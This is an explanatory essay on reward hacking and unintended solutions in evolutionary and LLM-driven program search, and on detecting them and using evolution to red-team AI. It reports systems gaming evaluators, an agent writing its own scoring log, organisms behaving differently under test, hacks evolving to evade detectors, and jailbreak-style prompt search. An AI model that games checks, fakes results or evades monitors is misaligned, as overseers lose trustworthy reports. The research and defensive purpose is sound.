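The difference between ordinary noise and a loophole grows over many generations. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, model noisy fitness functions and treat the effect of the noise as a delay in the search. If a candidate scored well because its test happened to be easy, its children are no more likely than others to get easy tests. In the Price equation, the selection term raises the parents' average luck and the transmission term cancels that gain. Behaviour that exploits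 a loophole is encoded in the genome, so the children inherit it. For the same reason, retesting a winner under fresh random conditions will usually expose luck, but an exploit of a fixed fault will score just as well the second time.

### What is easy to find, and what survives copying

Selection can favour a solution only after the search has found it, and solutions differ greatly in how many genomes produce them. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. Evolution set the strength of the connections between the sensors and the wheels. The textbook design, by Valentino Braitenberg, connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers smoothly towards the light. Watson and Ficici wanted to see whether evolution would rediscover it.

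Instead of Braitenberg's solution, some robots evolved to back into the light, and others to reach it by spinning in off-centre loops that drifted towards it. According to Lehman and colleagues, a very large part of the space of possible genomes makes the robot spin, while Braitenberg's solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part.

If several solutions score well enough to take over, the one the search finds first has a large advantage. A loophole that appears ten generations before the intended behaviour may already fill 64% of a population of 1,000. This helps explain why Sims got falling towers before walkers. When a language model writes the mutations, the common solutions are the ones the model tends to write, such as dropping a slice from a line of Python.

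Spinning, however, worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not react quickly enough. It tolerated differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. A solution that many genomes produce also has an advantage during copying, because a mutation is less likely to destroy it.

That advantage can become a problem of its own. In genetic programming, evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, which researchers call *bloat*. Useless code doesn't raise a program's score, but it gives mutations somewhere harmless to land. Suppose that every child receives one random change, that a change to a working instruction ruins it, and that a change to useless code has no effect. A program with 20 working and 20 useless instructions has sound children half of the time. One with 20 working and 180 useless instructions has them 90% of the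 time. If the two lineages start out equal and selection removes only the ruined children, after ten generations the bloated one is more numerous by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx 357$$

even though the two programs always score the same. Bloat makes each test slower, and it also stalls the search, because most mutations no longer change what a program does.

In a similar case, experimenters let evolution set its own mutation rate, hoping for better results, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better for a while, but then it can't improve further. Lehman and colleagues report that the effect disappears when selection does not force the search to focus on short-term gains.

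Copying can even protect a trait that selection opposes. In Aevol, another artificial-life system, organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When the experimenters increased this penalty, most populations soon lost the genes for secretion. Some consistently kept them because those genes overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. No documented loophole is known to have survived this way, but the result is a reason to doubt that a penalty introduced late in a run will always remove what has already evolved.

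### The cases side by side

The table compares cases from the earlier sections. Its last column is an inference about ordinary use and not a record of harm.

| Case | Where the fault lay | How people noticed | What fixed it | Risk in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling towers | Score counted speed gained by falling | They watched the creatures | Bodies settled before scoring began | A useless robot |
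| Feldt's braking controllers | Force calculation overflowed to zero | Near-perfect results came too soon | No fix recorded | A wrecked aircraft and an injured pilot |
| GenProg's deleted answer files | Candidates could delete the evaluator's files | Visibly broken programs had perfect scores | Changes to the score or limits on behaviour | Lost files and a broken program |
| GenProg's libtiff patches | Most tests checked only the exit code | Other researchers reran and examined the patches | Better tests, which left hardly any patches | A reopened security hole |
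| Ofria's digital organisms | Candidates could behave differently in the test | Replication rates began to rise again | Measurement in the population itself | Behaviour that is safe only during tests |
| Layzell's radio | Score ignored where the signal came from | The output was weak and unstable | No fix recorded | A circuit that fails away from the bench |
| Thompson's tone detector | Tests covered one part of one chip, near one temperature | He moved, heated and cooled the circuit | More evolution in the new position; wider tests planned | Errors in a hot or cold room |
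| CacheCraft's memory policies | Evaluator never counted the tokens kept | The score nearly equalled that of a full cache | A strict check on the number of tokens | No memory saved |
| The AI CUDA Engineer | Candidates could avoid the correctness check | An outsider examined published code | A more robust evaluator | Wrong results in other people's software |
| Agent 114 | The agent's own code wrote the log used to score it | The team read its code | No fix recorded | Invented test results that people trust |
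| Shao's evolved workflow | Score ignored refusals of harmful requests | Separate safety tests | A safety instruction, which helped a little | Harmful code for anyone who asks |

In several cases, including Feldt's and CacheCraft's, people noticed the exploit because the score was too good. They would not have noticed an exploit this way if it had raised the score by only a few per cent. To catch the others, people had to look at something besides the score, such as the code, a video or the results of a different test.

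An exploit's risk has little to do with its ingenuity. Feldt's integer overflow and the deletions in libtiff were crude but dangerous, while Sims's somersaulting creatures were far more inventive but harmless.

Two of the rows, Adrian Thompson's tone detector and the evolved workflow, involve no loophole. The Price equation still covers them because it applies to any property, including dependence on a particular chip and a tendency to answer harmful requests. Nothing in either experiment selected against these properties.

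### What stories chosen for surprise can show

Most of the older rows come from the collection that Lehman and colleagues chose from about 90 anecdotes. They conclude from the number and variety of the anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution, but the anecdotes can't show this without a count of the experiments that produced none. Ninety incidents could come from 900 experiments, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand. The collection also leaves out any exploits that nobody noticed.

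Better figures now exist for a few tasks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of program evolution, 120 on each of five tasks and all using the language model gpt-5-mini, and checked whether the winning programs did the intended task.

On PRISM, where programs schedule requests to a language-model server, 22 of 120 winners failed the check. The scorer would accept a program that served only 2% of the requests. On a transaction-scheduling task, 3 of 120 winners failed, and one of these scored five times as much as the best independently written program by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. On Cloudcast, which plans data broadcasts, two of the 113 winners that the team could rerun sent no data. Another two misreported their costs, which was possible because the simulator took prices from the candidate's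 plan instead of the real network. Two geometry problems, whose evaluators checked the output themselves, had no failures in 240 runs.

The rate ranged from zero to 18% with the same model and search methods, which suggests that it depends mainly on the evaluator. It may also depend on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winners they checked had scheduled every transaction. Five tasks are too few to estimate a rate for program evolution in general.

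A low failure rate per run can still cause trouble, because people run a search many times and keep the best result. At 3 failures in 120 runs, a batch of 40 has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure, and if the program from that run scores highest, the user will keep it.

The other difficulty with the anecdotes is that some surprises are good solutions. In work by Antoine Cully and his colleagues, a six-legged robot needed many different gaits so that it could keep walking after damage. They used MAP-Elites, the quality diversity method that OpenEvolve also uses, to find the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that one combination, in which no foot ever touched the ground, was impossible. The search found a gait for it in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

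The gait was what the team had asked for, and a robot with broken feet might need it. On a robot with a camera on its back, the same gait would be a failure. Whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on the intended goal, and researchers sometimes work out the details of that goal only after they see the result.

Another success in the collection seems less robust. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients whose end they could not sense, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. But one organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number, exactly where the trail ended. Lehman and colleagues call this elegant, but a fixed count would presumably stop the organism in the wrong place on a longer trail.

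When Babak Hodjat's system solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules, he suspected a fault in the scoring and tested the solution on every possible input. It was correct on all of them, because it used the order in which the logic engine applied its rules. Most problems have too many possible inputs to test this way.

In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found movements that struck the box against the gripper hard enough to force the fingers open, and the arm then held the box firmly. This is an impressive way to cope with a broken part, but it would have been a serious failure if someone had disabled the gripper for safety. Selection would produce the behaviour in the same way in either case, so surprise alone is a poor test of whether a result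 is good or bad.

### Repeated selection, or just picking the best score

If exploits win because people keep whatever scores best, evolution may not be the cause. Oved and colleagues found that evolution often adds little in language-model systems, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Researchers usually justify program evolution by comparing it with *independent sampling*, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. They normally allow both methods the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt also contains the parent program and examples from the archive. Oved and colleagues found that an evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens to generate, while an independent one took between 4,000 and 6,000. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling could produce about six times as many programs.

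Three evolutionary methods were compared with independent sampling on the five tasks, at equal cost and without the exploits. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, evolution was ahead by 5% or less, or very slightly behind. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution was ahead by 23% to 28% on that problem, apparently because it could keep improving a good arrangement in small steps.

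The size of the advantage also depends on the model. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. Oved and colleagues add that their budget limit favoured sampling, since evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped. Still, the results show that picking the best of many independent programs can achieve much of evolution's benefit.

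Picking the best-scoring candidate is also enough to produce reward hacking. The calculation with the rare error of 20 involved no inheritance, and RSRepair's random search accepted false patches for the same reason GenProg did. An engineer who replaced evolution with independent sampling but kept a faulty evaluator would still be choosing programs by a faulty score.

Repeated selection makes some exploits much easier to reach. Suppose an exploit needs three particular changes, each with a probability of one in 1,000. Independent sampling would need about a billion attempts to produce all three together. If each change raises the score a little, selection can preserve the earlier changes until the next one appears, and the total falls to about 3,000 attempts. Charles Ofria's organisms could build up their evasion in stages because harmless intermediate steps survived. This advantage is smaller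 when a language model can write all three changes at once, which may partly explain why Oved and colleagues found such narrow margins.

Selection also fills the population with copies of an exploit. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. In three runs, Oved and colleagues found only programs with the exploit in the upper part of the archive, and had to exclude those runs. If one of 8,000 independently written programs cheats, a user can delete it and take the next best, but in an evolved archive the next best may well be a descendant of the deleted program.

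It is less clear whether evolution finds exploits more often than independent sampling in the first place. The cheating scheduler's fivefold lead suggests that none of the 8,000 independent programs had found the same trick. But evolution found it in only three of 120 attempts, which together produced 24,000 programs, or about one discovery per 8,000 programs. At that rate, a sample of 8,000 independent programs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

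Independent sampling would hardly have worked in the older cases. A random genome in Sims's experiments almost never produces a creature that walks, and Paul Layzell's random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillated. Those experimenters needed many generations of selection to get anything useful, and had to accept the exploits that selection also produced.

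## Preventing and detecting unintended solutions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five ways an AI system can cause an accident, and Lehman worked out how each could arise in evolutionary computation. Three are negative side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift, which was the problem with Adrian Thompson's tone detector. The fourth is *scalable oversight*, the problem of a score that is accurate but takes too many resources to use on every candidate. The fifth is *safe exploration*, which concerns the harm a system can do while still learning. Evolutionary researchers already had techniques that might help with most of these problems, though they had usually developed them for other reasons.

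### Letting people choose the parents

Lehman suggests addressing both side effects and reward hacking with *interactive evolution*, in which a person looks at the candidates and picks the parents. Someone who sees a robot knock over a vase can reject that robot even if nobody thought to write a rule about vases.

The main limit on having people judge candidates is their patience. Judging every creature in Karl Sims's experiments, which had 300 creatures and up to 100 generations, would have taken up to 30,000 judgements, or about 83 hours at ten seconds each. Besides training a model of people's preferences, Lehman suggests dividing the selection among many people. People could also demonstrate acceptable behaviour, which may take less of their time than judging every candidate.

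Lehman also points to two ideas from machine learning that might reduce side effects. One is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, although cleaning also changes them. The other is to aim for a good enough score instead of the highest one. If the office in Lehman's example contains five messes and the score stops rising at 5, a robot gains nothing by tipping over the bin to make more messes. But this works only if the designer knows roughly what a robot would score by cleaning only the original messes.

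### Cheap scores and occasional expensive checks

Scoring the cleaning robot accurately might require someone to test the carpet for dirt before and after each run. It is much easier to let the robot measure how much dirt it picks up, or to have a person glance at the room. Lehman warns that a robot rewarded for picking up dirt might knock over a plant to get more of it, and one rewarded for how clean the room looks might hide the mess under a rug.

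When tests are resource-intensive, researchers in evolutionary computation train a *surrogate*, a model that predicts a candidate's score from the results so far. They use the surrogate to score most candidates and run the real test on a few, adding those results to the training data. Lehman is particularly interested in surrogates that also choose which candidates should get the real test.

That choice matters for safety because a surrogate can have its own loopholes. Suppose ten of 10,000 candidates get the surrogate's highest scores by exploiting an error in it, and the budget allows 100 real tests. Testing 100 candidates at random gives only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, while testing the 100 with the highest predicted scores includes them all. Selection also takes parents from the top of the ranking, so an undetected error does the most damage there.

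### Mutations that change behaviour only slightly

Even a perfect fitness function would not solve the problem of safe exploration. A robot penalised for breaking vases still has to break one before selection can act on the penalty. Mutating a controller that walks safely can also produce one that makes the robot fall and damage itself. Lehman suspects that this problem cannot be solved without human oversight. A system can learn what is unsafe from an accurate model of the world, from labelled examples of every danger, or from someone who steps in to stop it, and all three require people's knowledge or time.

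A partial remedy is to limit how much a mutation changes behaviour. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this for large neural networks, in which a random change to thousands of weights usually destroys the network's abilities. In the paper, a mutation is "safe" if the child behaves much like its parent, even if the parent's behaviour was harmful.

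Their program records the inputs $X_1,\dots,X_I$ that the parent received during its own test. It then feeds them to the parent, with weights $w$, and to a proposed child, with weights $w+\delta$, and compares the outputs:

$$D(\delta)=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\bigl(\mathrm{NN}(X_i;w)_k-\mathrm{NN}(X_i;w+\delta)_k\bigr)^2$$

Here $k$ runs over the network's outputs. The comparison doesn't require running the robot again. In the simpler version of the method, the program picks a random direction for the mutation and adjusts the mutation's size until $D$ reaches a chosen value.

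A more effective version estimates each weight's sensitivity, meaning how strongly it affects the outputs, and divides the proposed change to that weight by its sensitivity. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 10 and another 0.1. A proposed change of 0.01 to both becomes 0.001 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so each moves the output by 0.01. Without this correction, the change to the first weight would move the output a hundred times as much as the change to the second.

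In some tasks, this method could evolve networks with hundreds of thousands of connections or more than a dozen layers, where ordinary mutation failed. The experiments measured how well evolution worked, not how many accidents it caused. Lehman later suggested that such methods could protect a physical robot. This is plausible, but $D$ is an average over situations that the parent has already met. If a child differs from its parent by 1 unit in one of 1,000 recorded moments and matches it in the rest, $D$ is only 0.001, even if the robot was at the top of a staircase at that moment. Gentle mutations also preserve a loophole as reliably as they preserve good behaviour.

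### Testing under varied conditions

According to Lehman, evolutionary robotics experiments often test a controller only in the situations used during selection, so its behaviour in other situations remains unknown. The obvious remedy is to vary the tests, as Thompson planned to do by evolving circuits on several chips at once. Lehman also suggests letting evolution continue as conditions change, or having the robot switch to a known safe controller when its situation looks unfamiliar.

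The evidence from program evolution is mixed on whether more varied tests help evolved programs generalise. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three program evolution systems on ten problems in computer systems research. In one problem, a program has to finish a job by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. They report that testing on only one pattern of availability made the evolved programs worse on unseen patterns. But in the comparison they show, the savings look similar and the methods rank the same with 3% of the training data as with all of it, which may be because the 3% already contained enough variety.

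### Tasks in which nothing can go wrong

Lehman observes that researchers usually remove these five problems before an experiment begins. They keep their simulated worlds bare and choose tasks that are easy to score. When they use a real robot, they supervise it closely and build safeguards specific to that machine. If the robot damages itself anyway, the accident is unlikely to appear in a paper. A method can therefore have an excellent published record without any evidence that it is safe.

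He proposed adding dangers to familiar tasks, such as deep holes in a maze, or trying evolution on gridworlds that DeepMind had designed to test for unsafe behaviour. Nilsen (2021) used the gridworlds in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo. In *reward tampering*, an agent changes its reward function or the information that the function receives.

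In the first gridworld, an agent has 100 steps to push a diamond into a goal area. At each step, it earns a point if the diamond is in the area and loses a point for each rock there. It can also visit a square that reverses the penalty for rocks. An agent that visits this square and then pushes everything into the goal can score 300, whereas the intended behaviour earns at most 93. A separate safety score, which the search did not use, counted points under the original rules.

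Nilsen compared four algorithms, with ten runs of a million evaluations each. NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks, selects high-scoring networks but protects those with unusual wiring. *Novelty search* ignores the score and selects agents that behave differently from earlier ones. The other two were MAP-Elites and a version of novelty search in which similar agents compete on score, both of which are quality diversity methods.

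The three methods that look for different behaviour need a *descriptor*, a set of numbers that defines which behaviours count as different. When the descriptor was the final positions of the diamond and the rocks, both quality diversity methods kept an agent with the perfect safety score of 93 in all ten runs. Novelty search usually kept one too. NEAT found agents that scored well by tampering, and the best safety score in its populations fell to zero. The variety in its networks' wiring did not preserve the intended solution, because different networks can behave identically.

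Novelty search failed at this task with a generic descriptor based only on which moves an agent made. The quality diversity methods still kept the safe solution in many runs, though they gradually lost safe agents.

Tampering was much easier in the second gridworld, where the agent had to water tomato plants that kept drying out. One square made every plant look watered, and an agent that stayed on it could score about 54. Reinforcement learning agents built to maximise the safety score manage about 15. With a descriptor based on how many plants an agent watered and how many squares it visited, all three diversity methods kept some agents that watered the plants, though not reliably well. With the generic descriptor, none of the methods kept a good agent. In all ten runs of novelty search with competition, every agent in the final population tampered.

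Nilsen concludes that evolutionary algorithms can be a useful tool against reward tampering. The results support a narrower claim, because even when the population contains a safe agent, the user still has to identify it. A user who picked the highest-scoring agent in the diamond task would get one that tampered. The tomato descriptor also comes close to measuring the intended goal, and Nilsen concedes that it may be unrealistically specific. A designer who can count the plants that an agent actually waters could put that count in the fitness function. Quality diversity seems most useful when a person can recognise good behaviour on sight but cannot write a formula for it, and has time to look through the results.

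### Invalid output and restricted edits

In program evolution, the simplest protection is to reject invalid output before scoring it, as CacheCraft's evaluator eventually did with policies that kept too many tokens. ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tried, lets only correct programs take part in evolution, but OpenEvolve does not have this restriction.

A gate catches only the unintended solutions that its rules cover. One of the ten problems was to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, evenly across several processors. An evolved program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.

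They also advise giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because a failed program may contain a good idea. In one run, a program exceeded its 600-second time limit, but a repaired version finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. This advice is compatible with a strict gate if programs are repaired first and then have to pass it. A low score alone is riskier, since the penalty has to outweigh whatever a program could gain by breaking the rule.

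Restricting what the language model can edit is another protection. Cheng and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it made small edits to a marked region. In a problem about placing models on processors, a rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the data-broadcasting task, rewritten programs cut costs 90% by failing to send some of the data. Cheng and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

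In one reported experiment, evolution modified a team of AI agents that write software together. The fitness function penalised failures of coordination and checking. The original team completed 40% of its programming tasks. Evolution raised this to 47% when it could change the agents' definitions and how they communicated, and to 53% when it could add new ways of checking work. When it could also change which agents were in the team, it removed the agent that checked the work. This avoided the penalty for failed checks, but the completion rate fell to 30%.

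Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend moving code out of the file if it does not need to evolve. They describe code outside the marked region as beyond the reach of small edits, but Poudel and colleagues later found that OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file. Moving code out of the file may therefore matter more than starting with small edits.

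### A second agent that inspects each program

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program evolution system that checks for hacks throughout the run. After each program is scored, a second agent reads its code. If the agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program cannot become a parent. AlphaEvolve's critique agent, by contrast, reviews an experiment before it starts.

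The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Each run had a total budget of 40 million tokens for writing and checking programs. In half of the conditions, the agents that wrote the programs could look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the best valid score from two runs in each condition and the average number of programs per run.

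| Model that wrote the programs | Database of past attempts | Second agent | Programs | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
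| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues say that detection improved the larger model's results, but the runs without a second agent scored at least as well in every comparison. With the larger model, checking used up part of the budget, which reduced the number of programs by about a quarter.

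Without the second agent, the larger model's highest recorded scores were above 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles have to fit inside an area of 1, so $\sum \pi r_i^2\le 1$, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\;\le\;\sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88$$

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when they reported the results of these runs. Such a rule takes almost no work and was enough to find equally good solutions here, even though hacks could become parents during the search. It would miss a fake score of 2.64, which would still beat every real solution in the table. The evaluator can catch such a fake by checking the circles for overlaps itself.

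Few problems have such an upper limit, so a second agent may be more useful for problems without one. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, but they compared only two models on one problem. They don't report how often the second agent flagged a legitimate program or missed a hack.

### Judges and held-out tests

Better figures on detection come from coding agents that solve one problem at a time, without evolution. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and left the test cases and the test script in the same folder, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They also asked language models to judge the submitted programs, and a person reviewed the suspicious ones.

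The judges did well on 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 12 of which the human reviewer counted as reward hacking. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 submissions, or about 1%. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on nine problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. On problems with clear specifications and correct tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors.

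The true miss rate could be higher. The reviewer looked at submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that escaped every method would probably not appear in the count. Gabor and colleagues also warn that in other studies, judges have done worse on larger programs. Evolved programs can run to thousands of lines, much longer than contest solutions.

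Held-out tests added little to what the judges found. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks and three were rough shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed all the visible and held-out tests. Some hacks failed even the visible tests, so checking only successful programs would have missed them.

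This seems to conflict with the student-homework study by Smith and colleagues, in which held-out tests exposed many bad patches. One likely reason is that Smith's two test suites came from different sources, whereas Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so both sets tend to have the same gaps. Held-out tests also cost less than a language model, and a misleading comment in the code cannot change their results. On the clearly specified problems, no hack got a wrong program past all the tests, so Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter.

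Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems with faulty tests, but on only one of the other 145. Repairing faulty tests may therefore prevent more hacks than a better judge would catch.

### Hacks that escape detection

If a detector is used to filter which programs can reproduce, it becomes part of the evaluator, and selection then favours whatever it fails to catch. Suppose a search produces 95 crude hacks, of which the detector catches 99%, and five subtle ones, of which it catches 20%. On average, about one crude hack and four subtle ones survive. The detector has removed 95% of the hacks, but subtle ones now make up about 80% of those that remain, up from 5%. If the surviving hacks outscore the programs that solve the task as intended, their descendants will fill the archive.

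Even a small miss rate matters when a search produces many hacks. The second agent in Vesper flagged an average of 26 programs per run in one condition. If a detector misses each of 26 hacks independently with probability 1/6, as GPT-5's two misses out of 12 suggest, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^{26}\approx 99\%$$

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance is still 23%. False alarms do much less harm, because a search can usually still succeed if it loses one legitimate program in a hundred.

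The clearest evidence that evolution can produce evasion comes from Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to hold back their replication only during his test. Unlike that test, Vesper's detector reads the code, so a branch that checks for the test would be visible. Evolution could still favour hacks that look like ordinary programming, such as CacheCraft's missing slice. Vesper's runs were short, with a few hundred programs each, which left little time for evasion to evolve.

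The Vesper experiments don't show whether this happened, because nobody checked the accepted programs for hacks that the second agent had missed. A later experiment could test for it by running two different detectors and using only one to choose which programs become parents. If the other detector flags a growing share of the archive over the generations, and people confirm that those programs are hacks, the search is selecting for hacks that the first detector misses.

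## Evolutionary search as a way to find faults in AI systems

A search that exploits every fault it meets hinders engineers who want a working design, but it helps testers find the faults. The tester evolves inputs for the system under test and gives the highest scores to inputs that make it fail. Robert Feldt proposed this for software after his experience with the braking controllers.

Suppose a program crashes only when one of its inputs, a 32-bit number, is exactly 1,000,000. A random test has a chance of about one in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. But the crash depends on a comparison in the code, and the tester can record how far each input $x$ is from satisfying it:

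$$d(x)=|x-1{,}000{,}000|$$

If inputs with a smaller $d$ leave more offspring, the search can approach the fatal value in steps. Without a graded score like this, all inputs that don't crash the program rank equally, so selection can't favour any of them. Coverage-guided fuzzers address this problem by mutating inputs and keeping any that make the program run code no earlier input had reached, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

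### A grid of different failures

MAP-Elites, the quality diversity method used in OpenEvolve and in the work on six-legged robots discussed earlier, combines the two ideas. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes it in full. The user chooses a performance measure $f(x)$ and a few features $b(x)$ in which solutions should differ, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. The search tries to find the best candidate for every cell.

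For a simulated self-driving car, the features could be how foggy it is and how many pedestrians are nearby, and the score could be higher the closer the car comes to hitting someone. The program first generates some random scenarios, measures their features and puts each one in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score. It then picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the scenario there, and runs the result in the simulator. If the parent has thick fog and two pedestrians and the mutation adds a third, the child competes only with the scenario in the cell for thick fog and three pedestrians. If the car missed someone by 1.2 metres in that scenario and by 0.8 metres in the child, the child replaces it. The program keeps picking and mutating scenarios in this way until it runs out of time.

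Mouret and Clune say that searching all the cells at once can work better than searching each one separately, because a good candidate for one cell is often a small mutation away from a good candidate for another.

A tester can learn more from the finished grid than from the single worst scenario. If the near misses all lie in the foggy rows, the camera is a likely cause, whereas one near miss in fog with three pedestrians could have many explanations. An ordinary search also tends to return many versions of the same failure. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this problem in tests of language models, where using a single score for harmfulness can repeatedly select one effective family of attacks.

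### Images that a network labelled with near certainty

An early application to AI was partly accidental. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures for AlexNet, a vision network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball". They used MAP-Elites with one cell per class and scored each picture by AlexNet's confidence that it belonged to that class. A new picture could replace the current one in any cell where it scored higher. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were abstract patterns or coloured static, and AlexNet labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence.

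How well the search fooled the network depended on the genome. When the genome listed the colour of every pixel, the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had pictures that scored at least 99%. The other genome encoded a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. A simpler network that reads handwritten digits was even easier to fool. Within 50 generations, every run had produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

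Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how such networks learn. AlexNet only has to tell classes apart, so it can classify a picture as a starfish from the features that separate starfish from other classes, such as orange against blue water, even if the picture doesn't look like a whole starfish. AlexNet also has to divide 100% of its confidence among its 1,000 classes, none of which means "no object". Its training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, but it assigns a class to every image in that space.

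Some of the faults appeared in more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting points, the two gave the same label to about 64% of the evolved pictures, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Averaging the confidence of three different networks made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations it had still found pictures for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%.

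### How unrecognisable the pictures were

Nguyen and colleagues called the pictures unrecognisable but conceded that some resembled their class once the viewer knew the label. To test this, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 volunteers 48 of the patterned pictures, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the network had chosen. The volunteers were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants did better than chance.

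That last figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a participant could count as better than chance by matching the network on two pictures out of 48. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of participants would have passed even if blindfolded. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

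Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using wrong answers that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. So people can often see the colour or texture that the network responds to, and a few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like their class. But "unrecognisable" is a fair description of most of them.

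Newer networks can still be fooled. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got similar figures, then tested two later designs. ResNet-50 was harder to fool with patterned pictures, with a median confidence of 52%. ViT-B/16, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), was easier to fool with static than AlexNet, and its median confidence was 95%.

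They also found that a simple evolutionary search is enough. Their own method starts with one black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the network's confidence rises. With at most 50,000 attempts per class, it reached a median confidence of 97% to 99.6% on the three networks and left more than 96% of the pixels black.

### Test prompts for language models

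*Red teaming* a language model means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automated this with MAP-Elites. One side of the grid listed ten categories of risk, such as violence or self-harm, and the other ten styles of request. A language model wrote variations of prompts already in the grid, the model under test answered them, and a third model judged the answers.

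The judge compared the new answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell and picked the less safe one. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this to a score out of ten because a fixed scale cannot distinguish a prompt that already has the top score from one that causes a worse failure, and because they expected the search to exploit a numerical score more easily.

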